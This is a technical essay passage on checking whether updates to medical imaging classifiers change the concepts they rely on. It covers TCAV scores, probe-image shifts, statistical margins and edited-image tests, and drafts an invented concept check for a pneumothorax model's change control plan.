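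Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the method used to fit the CAV mattered less. They calculated TCAV scores for the concept "dog" in 1,000 ImageNet classes, and different fitting methods gave strongly correlated results. Most of the differences were a small constant shift. However, they did not test a change of probe images, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the choice of images among the causes of unstable concept scores.

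### Four scores instead of two

A maker can separate the two changes by running both versions on both sets of images. Suppose it measures how strongly a pneumothorax model uses chest drains and gets these invented scores:

| | Old images | New images | Effect of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| New version | 0.32 | 0.47 | +0.15 |
| Effect of the update | +0.02 | +0.02 | |

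If the maker tested each version only on that version's own images, it would report a rise from 0.30 to 0.47. The change in images accounts for 0.15 of that 0.17 rise, and the update accounts for 0.02. This calculation is similar to the learning and potential measures that Burgon and colleagues apply to accuracy.

The images can have this effect even if the model treats each kind of patient exactly as before. Suppose the score is the share of images in which the drain raises the pneumothorax score, and that for the old version this share is 20% on ordinary wards and 70% in intensive care. If intensive care supplies a fifth of the old images and half of the new ones, the old version's scores are:

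old images: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30

new images: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45

The whole effect then comes from the mix of patients. A maker that knows where each image came from can report the two groups separately or weight both sets to the same mix.

This problem is easy to overlook even in a controlled experiment. In another test, Piratla and colleagues pasted the letter U or Z onto pictures of cars and planes. They trained three models, with the U on all, half or none of the cars. As expected, the importance of the U for the class "car" fell from one model to the next. But the team tested each model on images with the same mix of letters as its own training set, so the probe images changed along with the model. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the fall came from the models. Running all three models on all three sets of images would have separated the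 effect of the model from the effect of the images.

### When the update has different effects on different images

In the table, the update has the same effect on both sets of images. Suppose instead that it raises the share in intensive care from 70% to 80% and leaves the share on the wards at 20%. The new version then scores 0.32 on the old images and 0.50 on the new ones. The total rise is 0.20. The update accounts for 0.02 of it if measured on the old images and 0.05 if measured on the new ones. Both figures are correct, because the effect of the update depends on the mix of patients, but their average, 0.035, is not the effect on either set.

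The four scores alone do not show why the effects differ. The new version may rely on drains more in intensive care, as in this example. Or the old version may have failed to recognise drains in images from a new scanner, so it could not use them. A third possibility is that the CAV represents monitoring wires instead of drains in the new images.

The maker could investigate by splitting the images by ward, checking how accurately a probe detects drains for each model version on each image set, and digitally removing drains from images in both sets. With TCAV, it could also change the images used to fit the CAV separately from those used to calculate the score. Combining two model versions, two sets of concept images and two sets of pneumothorax images would give eight scores.

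The choice of scale can also change which set of images shows the larger effect. Suppose an update raises a score from 0.80 to 0.90 on the old images and from 0.95 to 0.98 on the new ones. In percentage points, the effect is larger on the old images (10 against 3). In odds, it is larger on the new images, where the odds rise from 19 to 49 (a factor of 2.58), than on the old ones, where they rise from 4 to 9 (a factor of 2.25). A maker should choose the scale before it sees the results.

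### Which probe images to use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the model's training images. If two versions were trained on different data, following this advice can mean using a different probe set for each.

The old images may come from scanners that the new version has not been trained for, so its concept scores on them may be a poor guide to how it will behave in use. This is a real risk, because Wu and colleagues' pneumothorax models became much less accurate at their original hospitals after retraining elsewhere. The new images may show equipment or patients that the old version never encountered. If the old version's drain score is low on these images, it may be unable to recognise drains there. The update would then seem to have added a concept that the old version already used on familiar images.

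A maker could report results on both sets and add a common set that includes only the kinds of patients and scanners found in both versions' training data. The common set gives the fairest comparison of the models, but it leaves out the new scanners that may have been the reason for the update.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe a way to check how well a set of probe images suits a model. They kept the scene classifier's extractor, reset its last layer and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the original model's predictions. If the probe images covered everything the original model had learned to distinguish, the two models' predictions should almost always match. They matched on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier tested with probe images from the same collection as its training images, they matched on 89.3%. The tests also differed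 in the number of images and classes, which probably explains part of the gap.

A maker could repeat this for each version of the model on each image set. For a pneumothorax model, the maker should compare the numerical scores, because a copy that always answered no could still agree with most of the model's yes-or-no answers.

### A concept in only a dozen images

The change in images can also leave too few examples of a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. At the rates they report, the test sets would include about 240 dog images from Pascal but only about 20 from ADE20k.

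Suppose a new set of X-rays has just 12 images with a particular kind of drain. For each version, the maker counts the images in which digitally removing the drain lowers the pneumothorax score. The count is 6 of 12 for the old version and 9 of 12 for the new one, which looks like a large increase, from 50% to 75%. But the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method, is 25% to 75% for the old version and 47% to 91% for the new one. More images would narrow the interval:

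| Images in which removing the drain lowers the score | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 90 of 120 | 75% | 67% to 82% |
| 900 of 1,200 | 75% | 72% to 77% |

Both versions read the same images, so McNemar's test, which counts only the results that changed, is more suitable than comparing the intervals. Even if three images went from no effect to an effect and none went the other way, p would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. At least six of the 12 results would have to change, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05.

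These intervals also account only for chance in which patients the set includes, not for differences between hospitals or variation from refitting a CAV. If the drain appears in 0.5% of X-rays, a maker would need about 24,000 unselected images to find 120 examples, so searching for them deliberately would be better. If the maker finds none, it should record the concept as untested instead of giving it a score of zero.

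### Skin photographs from two sources

Concept scores also shift between sources of medical images. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained bottleneck models on 3,479 skin photographs from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection. These models first predict 22 named concepts, then use them to choose between two diagnostic classes. When the team tested them on 656 photographs from DDI, a collection with varied skin tones and uncommon diseases, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, from 75–78% to 62–66%.

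To find the concepts responsible, the team recorded the mean and standard deviation of each concept's score for each class in the original collection, then took four or eight photographs per class from the new one. Their rule puts the old mean and the new scores in one list and flags the concept if the list's standard deviation is at least 1.4 times the original standard deviation.

The team set a concept to zero if the rule flagged it in more than half of the classes, which here means both. They doubled any other flagged concept that normally scored high for the class. With eight photographs per class, these adjustments recovered between a quarter and a half of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy on the original collection by less than one point. Fine-tuning on the same photographs also helped on DDI in most cases, but it lowered accuracy on the original collection by 9 to 14 points.

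The rule can miss a large shift if all the scores move together. Suppose a concept had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the threshold is 0.28. If it scores 0.9 in all four new photographs, the list is 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and its standard deviation is only 0.12. For n new scores that all move by the same distance d, the standard deviation is:

d × √n / (n + 1)

To trigger the rule, d would have to be 3.5 times the original standard deviation with four photographs and about 4.5 times with eight, so adding photographs makes the rule less sensitive to a uniform shift. In this example, no uniform shift could trigger it, because the scores cannot go below 0 or above 1.

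In the published reviews of He and colleagues' work, one reviewer made the same general point, that a shift does not always increase the variation, and suggested a standard statistical test. The team replied that they preferred their rule for its simplicity. Another reviewer recommended rejection, partly because large shifts would leave the concept explanations unreliable even after the adjustment.

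The team's results for white blood cells support that concern. The cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, was mostly blue in the training images and pink in one of the test collections. A ResNet-34 bottleneck was 99.8% accurate on images from the original source but 37.4% accurate on the pink collection. Adjusting the concepts with four images per class raised accuracy there to 55.0%, and fine-tuning raised it to 75.7%.

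He and colleagues defended their method with another result from the skin photographs. Correcting wrong concept predictions by hand improved the diagnosis in all the models except the fine-tuned ones, where it helped little or made the diagnosis worse. The team had fine-tuned those models with diagnoses but no concept labels. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the link between the named concepts and the diagnosis. A maker could cause the same concept change by updating a bottleneck model in this way.

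### Dates and logos on retinal photographs

A maker may use a separate model to find concepts in its probe images, and that model can also react to irrelevant marks. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examined two such models, MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. It used both to look for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four collections.

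For each concept, the team masked parts of the image to see which ones the model's response depended on. They then added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service and repeated the analysis. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical explanations and 2/4 = 0.5 for two explanations that contain three regions each and share two.

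Adding a date hardly changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, with an index of 0.96 to 0.98. Adding the logo gave 0.91 to 0.99 in three collections but only 0.45 in the fourth. Its explanations for blood vessels were less stable, at 0.66 to 0.72 with the date and 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. The vision-language model's explanations were less stable for the optic disc, generally at 0.43 to 0.67, than for lesions, where the index with a date was at least 0.98.

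A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a model that gave the same answer for every image would be perfectly stable. The vision-language model's response for lesions barely depended on the date, but it was only weakly related to how much of the lesions the team had masked (correlations of 0.18 to 0.45, none statistically significant).

MedSAM's results also varied between collections when no marks were added to the images. The analysis located blood vessels with an accuracy of 62% to 92% under one way of weighting the masked images, and 69% to 78% under another. Each collection had only ten photographs, so some of this variation could be chance. The team did not retrain a diagnostic classifier, so their results concern the tools for finding concepts, not the effect of an update. But if a tool finds vessels more easily in the new images than in the old ones, a classifier's maker could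 mistake the difference for a change in the classifier.

### Detecting a shift concept by concept

Before comparing versions, a maker can check which concepts differ between the two image sets. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, proposed an early method for this, called concept bottleneck shift detection. A bottleneck model predicts the concepts in both sets, and a statistical test compares the predictions for each concept. If at least one concept differs significantly, the method reports a shift. It then ranks the concepts by dividing each one's test statistic t by the total:

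concept shift score = tᵢ / Σ t

Suppose the statistics are 0.30 for drains, 0.15 for monitoring wires and 0.05 for a printed letter. The scores are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so drains differ most. The scores would be the same if all three statistics were ten times smaller, so they show which concept shifted most but not whether the shift is large.

Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated shapes, using 10 to 10,000 test images. It correctly identified size as the most affected concept when they changed the size of the shapes, and position when they moved them. A rival method that used only the outputs of a shape classifier often missed these changes, because the outputs did not depend on size or position. Similarly, if a pneumothorax model's score hardly depends on a printed letter, monitoring the score will not reveal that the letter has become more common, although a retrained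 version could learn to use it.

Other methods detect shifts without concept labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, a team that includes FDA researchers, measured how far each image's features were from those of typical images. They plotted the distances on control charts, which raise an alarm when the values leave an expected range. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of images of the wrong type rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the charts detected the rise within two days. However, an alarm does not identify the visual pattern that changed, and wrong image types are much easier to detect than a gradual increase in drains.

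Concept-based detection can help a maker repair the comparison. If drains have become more common, the maker can report images with and without drains separately, weight the two sets to the same mix, or collect more examples of the rarer group. The approach of He and colleagues goes further and adjusts the model's concept scores. This changes the model's output, so a maker that used the approach in a device would have to treat the adjustment itself as an update.

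The method cannot show whether the classifier uses a concept, and it covers only concepts that somebody has named. It also cannot show whether a concept has become more common or the bottleneck model has become worse at recognising it. In the shape experiment, the bottleneck model's accuracy was 100% for size but only 52% for rotation, even without a shift. An expert would have to label a sample of the new images to distinguish the two explanations. If every pneumothorax patient in the new set has a drain, weighting cannot show how the new version performs on patients without one, and the maker will need other images.

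## A concept check written into an update plan

If a manufacturer wrote a concept check into its predetermined change control plan (PCCP), each new version of the model would have to pass the check before release. The check drafted here is for the invented pneumothorax classifier and does not come from any regulator or manufacturer. Its limits and results are also invented, to show how the parts of the check would work together.

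### What the concept method must pass first

A limit on a drain score is useful only if the score is reliable. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the FDA, proposes four criteria for the explanations that medical AI devices show to doctors. The right-hand column of the table adapts these criteria to a concept score.

| Criterion | Meaning | Test for a drain score |
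|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar images get similar explanations | The score barely changes when the tester rotates the X-rays slightly or refits the CAV with other drain-free images |
| Plausibility | The explanation matches what an expert would mark | The CAV's classifier responds to drains where a radiologist sees them |
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects how the model works | The score no longer differs from random scores after the tester randomises the model's weights, and it rises in a copy trained to rely on drains |
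| Usefulness | The explanation helps people do their task | Reviewers who see the scores notice a planted shortcut more often than reviewers who see only accuracy |

Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to two heatmap methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The team set no pass marks, leaving those to each application.

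Lago and colleagues test the criteria in the order shown and stop testing an explanation if it fails on plausibility. That order suits explanations displayed to doctors but not a search for shortcuts, because a correct explanation of a shortcut looks implausible. In their example, a classifier relies on patient information in the image background, and a heatmap that highlights this text has low plausibility and high fidelity. A maker should therefore judge the plausibility of its drain detector, as in the table, but not the plausibility of explanations of the classifier's output.

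### The draft

| Part of the check | Draft for the pneumothorax classifier |
|---|---|
| Concept to keep | Pleural line |
| Concept not to gain | Chest drain |
| Watch list | 18 other concepts, such as monitoring wires and corner letters |
| Unnamed changes | RDX image grids, rated by two radiologists |
| Frozen probe images | The 1,200 X-rays of the earlier example, set aside before the first update |
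| Fresh probe images | A new set for each update, from the scanners now in use |
| Margins | Ten repeated trainings of the old recipe |
| Confirmation | X-rays with the concept digitally added or removed |
| After a failure | Keep the old version in use, record the result and find the cause |

The maker runs both versions on both image sets, which separates the effect of the update from the effect of the images. Each set needs patients with and without a pneumothorax, and both groups need patients with and without a drain. Kina and Petersen used equal numbers of all four combinations in their test sets. The frozen set here has only 40 pneumothorax patients without a drain, so the maker should look for more of them.

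Finding those patients requires drain labels, which software can supply only in part. Kina and Petersen's drain classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a better one, with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on its test set, so all its errors there were false positives. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a drain and the detector performs equally well on them, at least a third of the images it selects will have no drain, and a radiologist would still have to confirm the labels.

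For unnamed changes, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) offers a rating scale. An AI model uses a row of chest X-rays with one feature's patches highlighted to rate that feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). In the draft, radiologists use this scale to rate RDX grids. Some grids compare the old version with the new one, and others compare two repeated trainings of the old recipe. The radiologists don't know which are which, so their ratings also show how suspicious a harmless retraining looks. If a grid from the real update gets a higher rating than any grid from the repeats, the radiologists name the pattern and the maker tests it with edited images.

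### Margins from repeated training

To find out how much a concept score changes by chance, the maker reruns the old training recipe on the old images with different random seeds. *Nanopath* (2026), a study of image networks for pathology, used this approach to measure variation in performance, training two recipes three times each. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004. The study treats an improvement as reliable if it exceeds 0.004. That threshold is fairly lenient, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If the estimate for the noisier recipe is right, about one in nine comparisons between two runs of that recipe would show a gain of that size by chance.

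Explanations can also vary between training runs. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers on the same data with three seeds. In one configuration, the three seeds led to three different patterns of explanation, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Coarser measures may be steadier. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that heatmaps can change with the seed, but its own shortcut measure, which scores whole image regions, stayed fairly stable in two network designs.

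A maker could copy the design of *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), a study of text classifiers. The study fine-tuned 200 models that differed only in their seed and kept those whose accuracy did not differ significantly. It then compared their explanations only on texts that all of them had labelled the same way. This prevents differences in accuracy from inflating the variation in explanations.

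The draft requires ten training runs because two hundred would be excessive for most makers and three would be too few. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be 0.5 to 6 times an estimate from three runs, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times an estimate from ten.

For each repeat, the maker calculates a TCAV score in a layer chosen in advance, with a newly fitted CAV. If s is the standard deviation of n scores, the margin for one more run is:

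margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The square root allows for error in the estimated mean. With ten runs and a 5% chance of a false alarm in the harmful direction, t is 1.83 and the margin is 1.92 × s.

| Concept | Mean of ten repeats | s | Limit | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural line | 0.81 | 0.04 | At least 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chest drain | 0.42 | 0.05 | At most 0.52 | 0.66 |

The new version is outside both limits. The maker repeats the calculation on the fresh images, using the same ten models, because a limit from one set of images may not suit another.

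These margins allow larger changes when the maker's training is more erratic, so the draft caps them at 0.15. If a margin would be wider than that, the score is too noisy to be useful and the maker goes straight to edited images.

### False alarms over many concepts

With 18 independent concepts on the watch list and a 5% threshold for each, a harmless update would have a 60% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

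The draft controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where m is the number of concepts and q is the permitted rate, and flags the first k concepts. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004 for monitoring wires, 0.03 for the heart border and 0.04 for the corner letter, and the rest are above 0.10. With 18 concepts and q = 10%, the first three thresholds are 0.0056, 0.0111 and 0.0167, so the maker flags only the wires. An ordinary 5% threshold would have flagged all three.

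This procedure excludes the pleural line and the drain, because missing a real change in either could harm patients, while a false alarm leads only to a further test.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, control the same rate when they select the concepts that matter to a single model. For each concept they create a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other concepts but carries no extra information about the diagnosis. They then fit a linear model to the real concepts and the knockoffs together. For concept j, they calculate:

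Wⱼ = |weight of the concept| − |weight of its knockoff|

A large positive W suggests that the concept matters. Knockoffs should produce negative values about as often as unimportant concepts produce positive ones, so the number of large negative values estimates how many discoveries are false.

Even so, the method selected more than 80% of the concepts learned in standard ways. Xu and colleagues explain that nearly every learned concept depends at least slightly on the diagnosis, so few have exactly zero importance. They added a penalty during training to reduce the number selected. The same difficulty arises in an update check because retraining changes almost every concept a little. A statistical test can show that a change is real, but the maker also needs a limit on how large a change may be.

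The maker can test the whole procedure by treating each of the ten repeats in turn as the new version and comparing it with the other nine. If several repeats fail, the limits are too tight. If none fails, the true false-alarm rate could still be roughly 25%, because ten runs are too few to rule that out.

### Removing the drain from the image

A flagged score may reflect a poor CAV, so the draft bases the final decision on edited images. *RoentMod* (2025), an editing tool for chest X-rays, was built partly for this kind of test. According to the paper, tubes and other devices can affect a model's predictions more than the disease does.

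*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used edited images to test for another shortcut, the view from which the X-ray was taken. It trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on data with three levels of bias, then changed the view in the test images. As the bias grew, AUC fell towards chance on the edited images and declined more gradually on the originals. The paper also warns against using the same image generator for both training and testing, because a classifier could learn to match that generator's edits.

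Image-editing programs make mistakes, and a drain is hard to separate from the collapsed lung beside it. *RadEdit* (2023) compares two programs, LANCE and RadEdit, on removing a pneumothorax while keeping the drain. In one example, LANCE also removed the drain. In another, it kept most of the drain but made the pneumothorax look like a wire. RadEdit did better because it uses outlines of both the drain and the pneumothorax, which the maker would have to draw.

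A classifier's response to an edited image can also have more than one explanation. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier continued to report medical devices after an editing program had removed them. *PRISM* suggests that the classifier had learned the correlation between devices and fluid around the lungs. Traces left by the editing program could have the same effect. The draft therefore includes a control edit, in which the program repaints the same areas without changing what they show.

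| Edit | Images | Old version: positive results | New version: positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the drain, keep the pneumothorax | 160 with both | 128 → 126 | 152 → 60 |
| Remove the pneumothorax, keep the drain | The same 160 | 128 → 22 | 152 → 121 |
| Control: repaint both areas unchanged | The same 160 | 128 → 127 | 152 → 150 |
| Add a drain | 873 healthy, without a drain | 87 → 92 | 40 → 384 |

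Compared with the control edit, removing the drain reduces the old version's positive results by one (0.6% of the images) and the new version's by 90 (56%). Removing the pneumothorax, and with it the visible lung edge, reduces the old version's positive results by 105 (66%) and the new version's by 29 (18%). Adding a drain to images of healthy patients raises the new version's false alarm rate from 5% to 44%.

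The draft allows the effect of the drain to grow by up to 5 percentage points and the effect of the pneumothorax to shrink by up to 5. The new version exceeds both limits by a wide margin, so the maker rejects it. The effect of the wires stays within the 5% limit. Removing them from 160 images changes two of the new version's decisions (1.3%, with a 95% interval that reaches 4.4%) and none of the old version's.

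The old version stays in use while the maker looks for the cause. If nearly all the new pneumothorax images show drains, the maker can add images of untreated patients and retrain. It should not keep retraining with new random seeds until a model passes. If one run in five would pass by luck, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one pass. The plan should therefore state how many candidates the maker may train, and the chosen one should also pass on images that were not used to choose it.

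### Declared change envelopes

The nearest formal proposal concerns language models. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, start from the FDA's plans and the EU's rule on predetermined changes. Both, they argue, presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. In their scheme, the developer declares a region of inputs, E, before training, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the region later. Any decision that changes outside E counts as leakage:

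leakage = P(new decision ≠ old decision | input outside E)

A certificate states that leakage is at most ε. If the true leakage is higher, the procedure issues the certificate with probability at most α. The procedure needs no correct answers, because it only compares the two versions' decisions.

Suppose ε is 2% and α is 5%. If 2% of the decisions outside E had changed, the chance of seeing no change in 149 random cases would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. So 149 cases without a change are enough for a single test with a fixed sample. Developers may prefer to check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are good enough, but this makes an ordinary test unreliable. In a simulation with leakage at exactly 2%, rechecking an ordinary limit every five cases wrongly certified 33% of updates. Usama and Qadir's methods allow continuous checking. They need 172 cases without a change if the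 developer fixes ε in advance, and 451 otherwise.

They then measured how much real updates change decisions outside the declared region. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on 2,000 medical questions and declared medical questions as the region. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the region and 9.9% outside it. Rerunning the old model with its inputs grouped differently changed only 0.7%. Accuracy outside the region rose by 1.1 points, although 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. Across the medical, legal and policy updates to their two main models, only about 7% to 36% of changed decisions fell inside the declared region. None of these updates could get a certificate, even at 5%.

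Penalizing departures from the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions greatly reduced leakage from the medical update, to 3.3%, or to 1.4% with a stronger penalty. The stronger version received a 5% certificate. However, the penalty removed part of the update's small medical gain. In an imaging model, it could also preserve a shortcut, as could other ways of preventing flips.

An envelope limits how much a model's outputs can change but doesn't limit changes in the concepts it uses. Leakage and the negative flip rate can therefore be zero even if the model switches from relying on the lung edge to relying on the drain.

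An envelope could still catch the invented update. Suppose the maker declares that only results from a new scanner will change. At least 142 decisions (12%) change on the 1,200 frozen images, all of which came from older scanners, so the update fails a 5% limit without anyone having to label a drain. However, a maker that retrains to improve accuracy on all patients would have to include every image in E, which would make the certificate meaningless.

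Average leakage can also hide large changes in a small group. The 40 pneumothorax patients without a drain make up 3.3% of the frozen images, so all of their results could change while total leakage stayed below 5%. In a test by Usama and Qadir that edited facts, overall leakage was 5.3%, but the update changed about 90% of the answers in one group of related questions. They recommend a separate certificate for each group that matters.

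### Decision rules in AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote software rules for deciding whether to release an updated medical model. AEGIS tests each candidate on a fixed "golden" set and a changing "drifting" set of recent cases, much like the frozen and fresh images in the draft. It then applies these rules in order:

1. Reject the model if its performance is below a safety floor.
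2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above the floor, or too far below a fixed reference.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the input data have drifted somewhat, or if a combined score for qualities such as fairness and explainability is too low.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so AEGIS can approve a new model and warn about the old one at the same time.

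In a test on sepsis prediction, AEGIS sent one update for review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference, more than the permitted drop of 0.015. The sensitivity was 0.702, still above the floor of 0.65. In a test on outlining brain tumours, AEGIS rejected a model that scored 0.707 because the last approved version had scored 0.742, even though the new score was above the floor of 0.676. Afdideh and colleagues stress that all their thresholds are illustrative.

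The sepsis test also ranked the model's inputs by importance. The correlation between this ranking and the first model's was 0.90 to 0.95 in stable updates and fell to 0.59 when the team deliberately corrupted the data. Sensitivity fell to 0.428 in the same update, so the ordinary test caught the problem without the ranking. The brain tumour test, the only one that used images, did not monitor explanations.

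Afdideh and colleagues suggest adding explainability limits to a PCCP. A drop in the explainability score could mean that the model's reasoning has shifted, and would lead to approval with extra monitoring. This is close to a concept check, but the score measures how heavily the model relies on a few inputs, so it could stay the same if the model's main cue changed from the lung edge to the drain. Approval with monitoring would also be too weak a response, since patients would already be exposed to the new version.

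### Objections to the check

Explanations can mislead the people who read them. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers performed worse when given deliberately incorrect computer marks, and others in which biased AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who call current explanations in healthcare a "false hope" because they do not reliably indicate when a model is wrong.

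This is a strong argument against showing concept scores to doctors as a reason to trust a result. The draft does not use them that way. Engineers use the scores to choose which edits to test, and the edited images determine the outcome. A clean report could still give the maker false confidence, especially about patterns nobody looked for. The plan should state that a pass on concepts cannot offset a failure on accuracy, and that a concept with too few images counts as untested.

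Detecting a concept in a model's activations may also be of little help in fixing the model's errors. Basu and colleagues tested language models on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom had urgent problems. A probe on one model's activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model itself flagged only 45% of the urgent ones. When the team changed activations to correct the misses, the best method fixed 19 of 79 and turned 4 of 65 correct answers into errors. Changing the activations of features from a sparse autoencoder fixed none. In a second model, built around named medical concepts, changing those concepts fixed 17 of 85 misses and turned 25 of 47 correct answers into errors.

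An AUC and a sensitivity are not directly comparable, and the experiment used text models, but the result is still a good reason not to repair a classifier by adjusting its activations. A maker that finds a shortcut can instead keep the old version and retrain on better images. The experiment also supports using edited images instead of probes for the final decision.

The most serious objection is that testing patients without drains is more direct. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, researchers have found the gap between patients with and without drains in two large public collections by comparing the groups alone. In the invented example, the update would immediately fail a minimum sensitivity of 70% for patients without a drain, with no need for ten extra trainings, a CAV or an image editor. The rest of the check would add work without changing the decision.

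A maker should run the subgroup test first. A performance test is sufficient when the suspect pattern has a name, the images have reliable labels, and there are enough patients with and without the pattern. It is also sufficient when the update changes only the threshold, because the scores stay the same.

The other parts are worth including when one of those conditions is not met. If almost every pneumothorax patient in the test set has a drain, edited images can substitute for images of patients without drains until the maker finds real ones. If nobody has thought of the pattern, there is no subgroup to test. A search such as RDX may then be the only way to find the pattern before it harms patients, even though the evidence for RDX does not yet include medical images.
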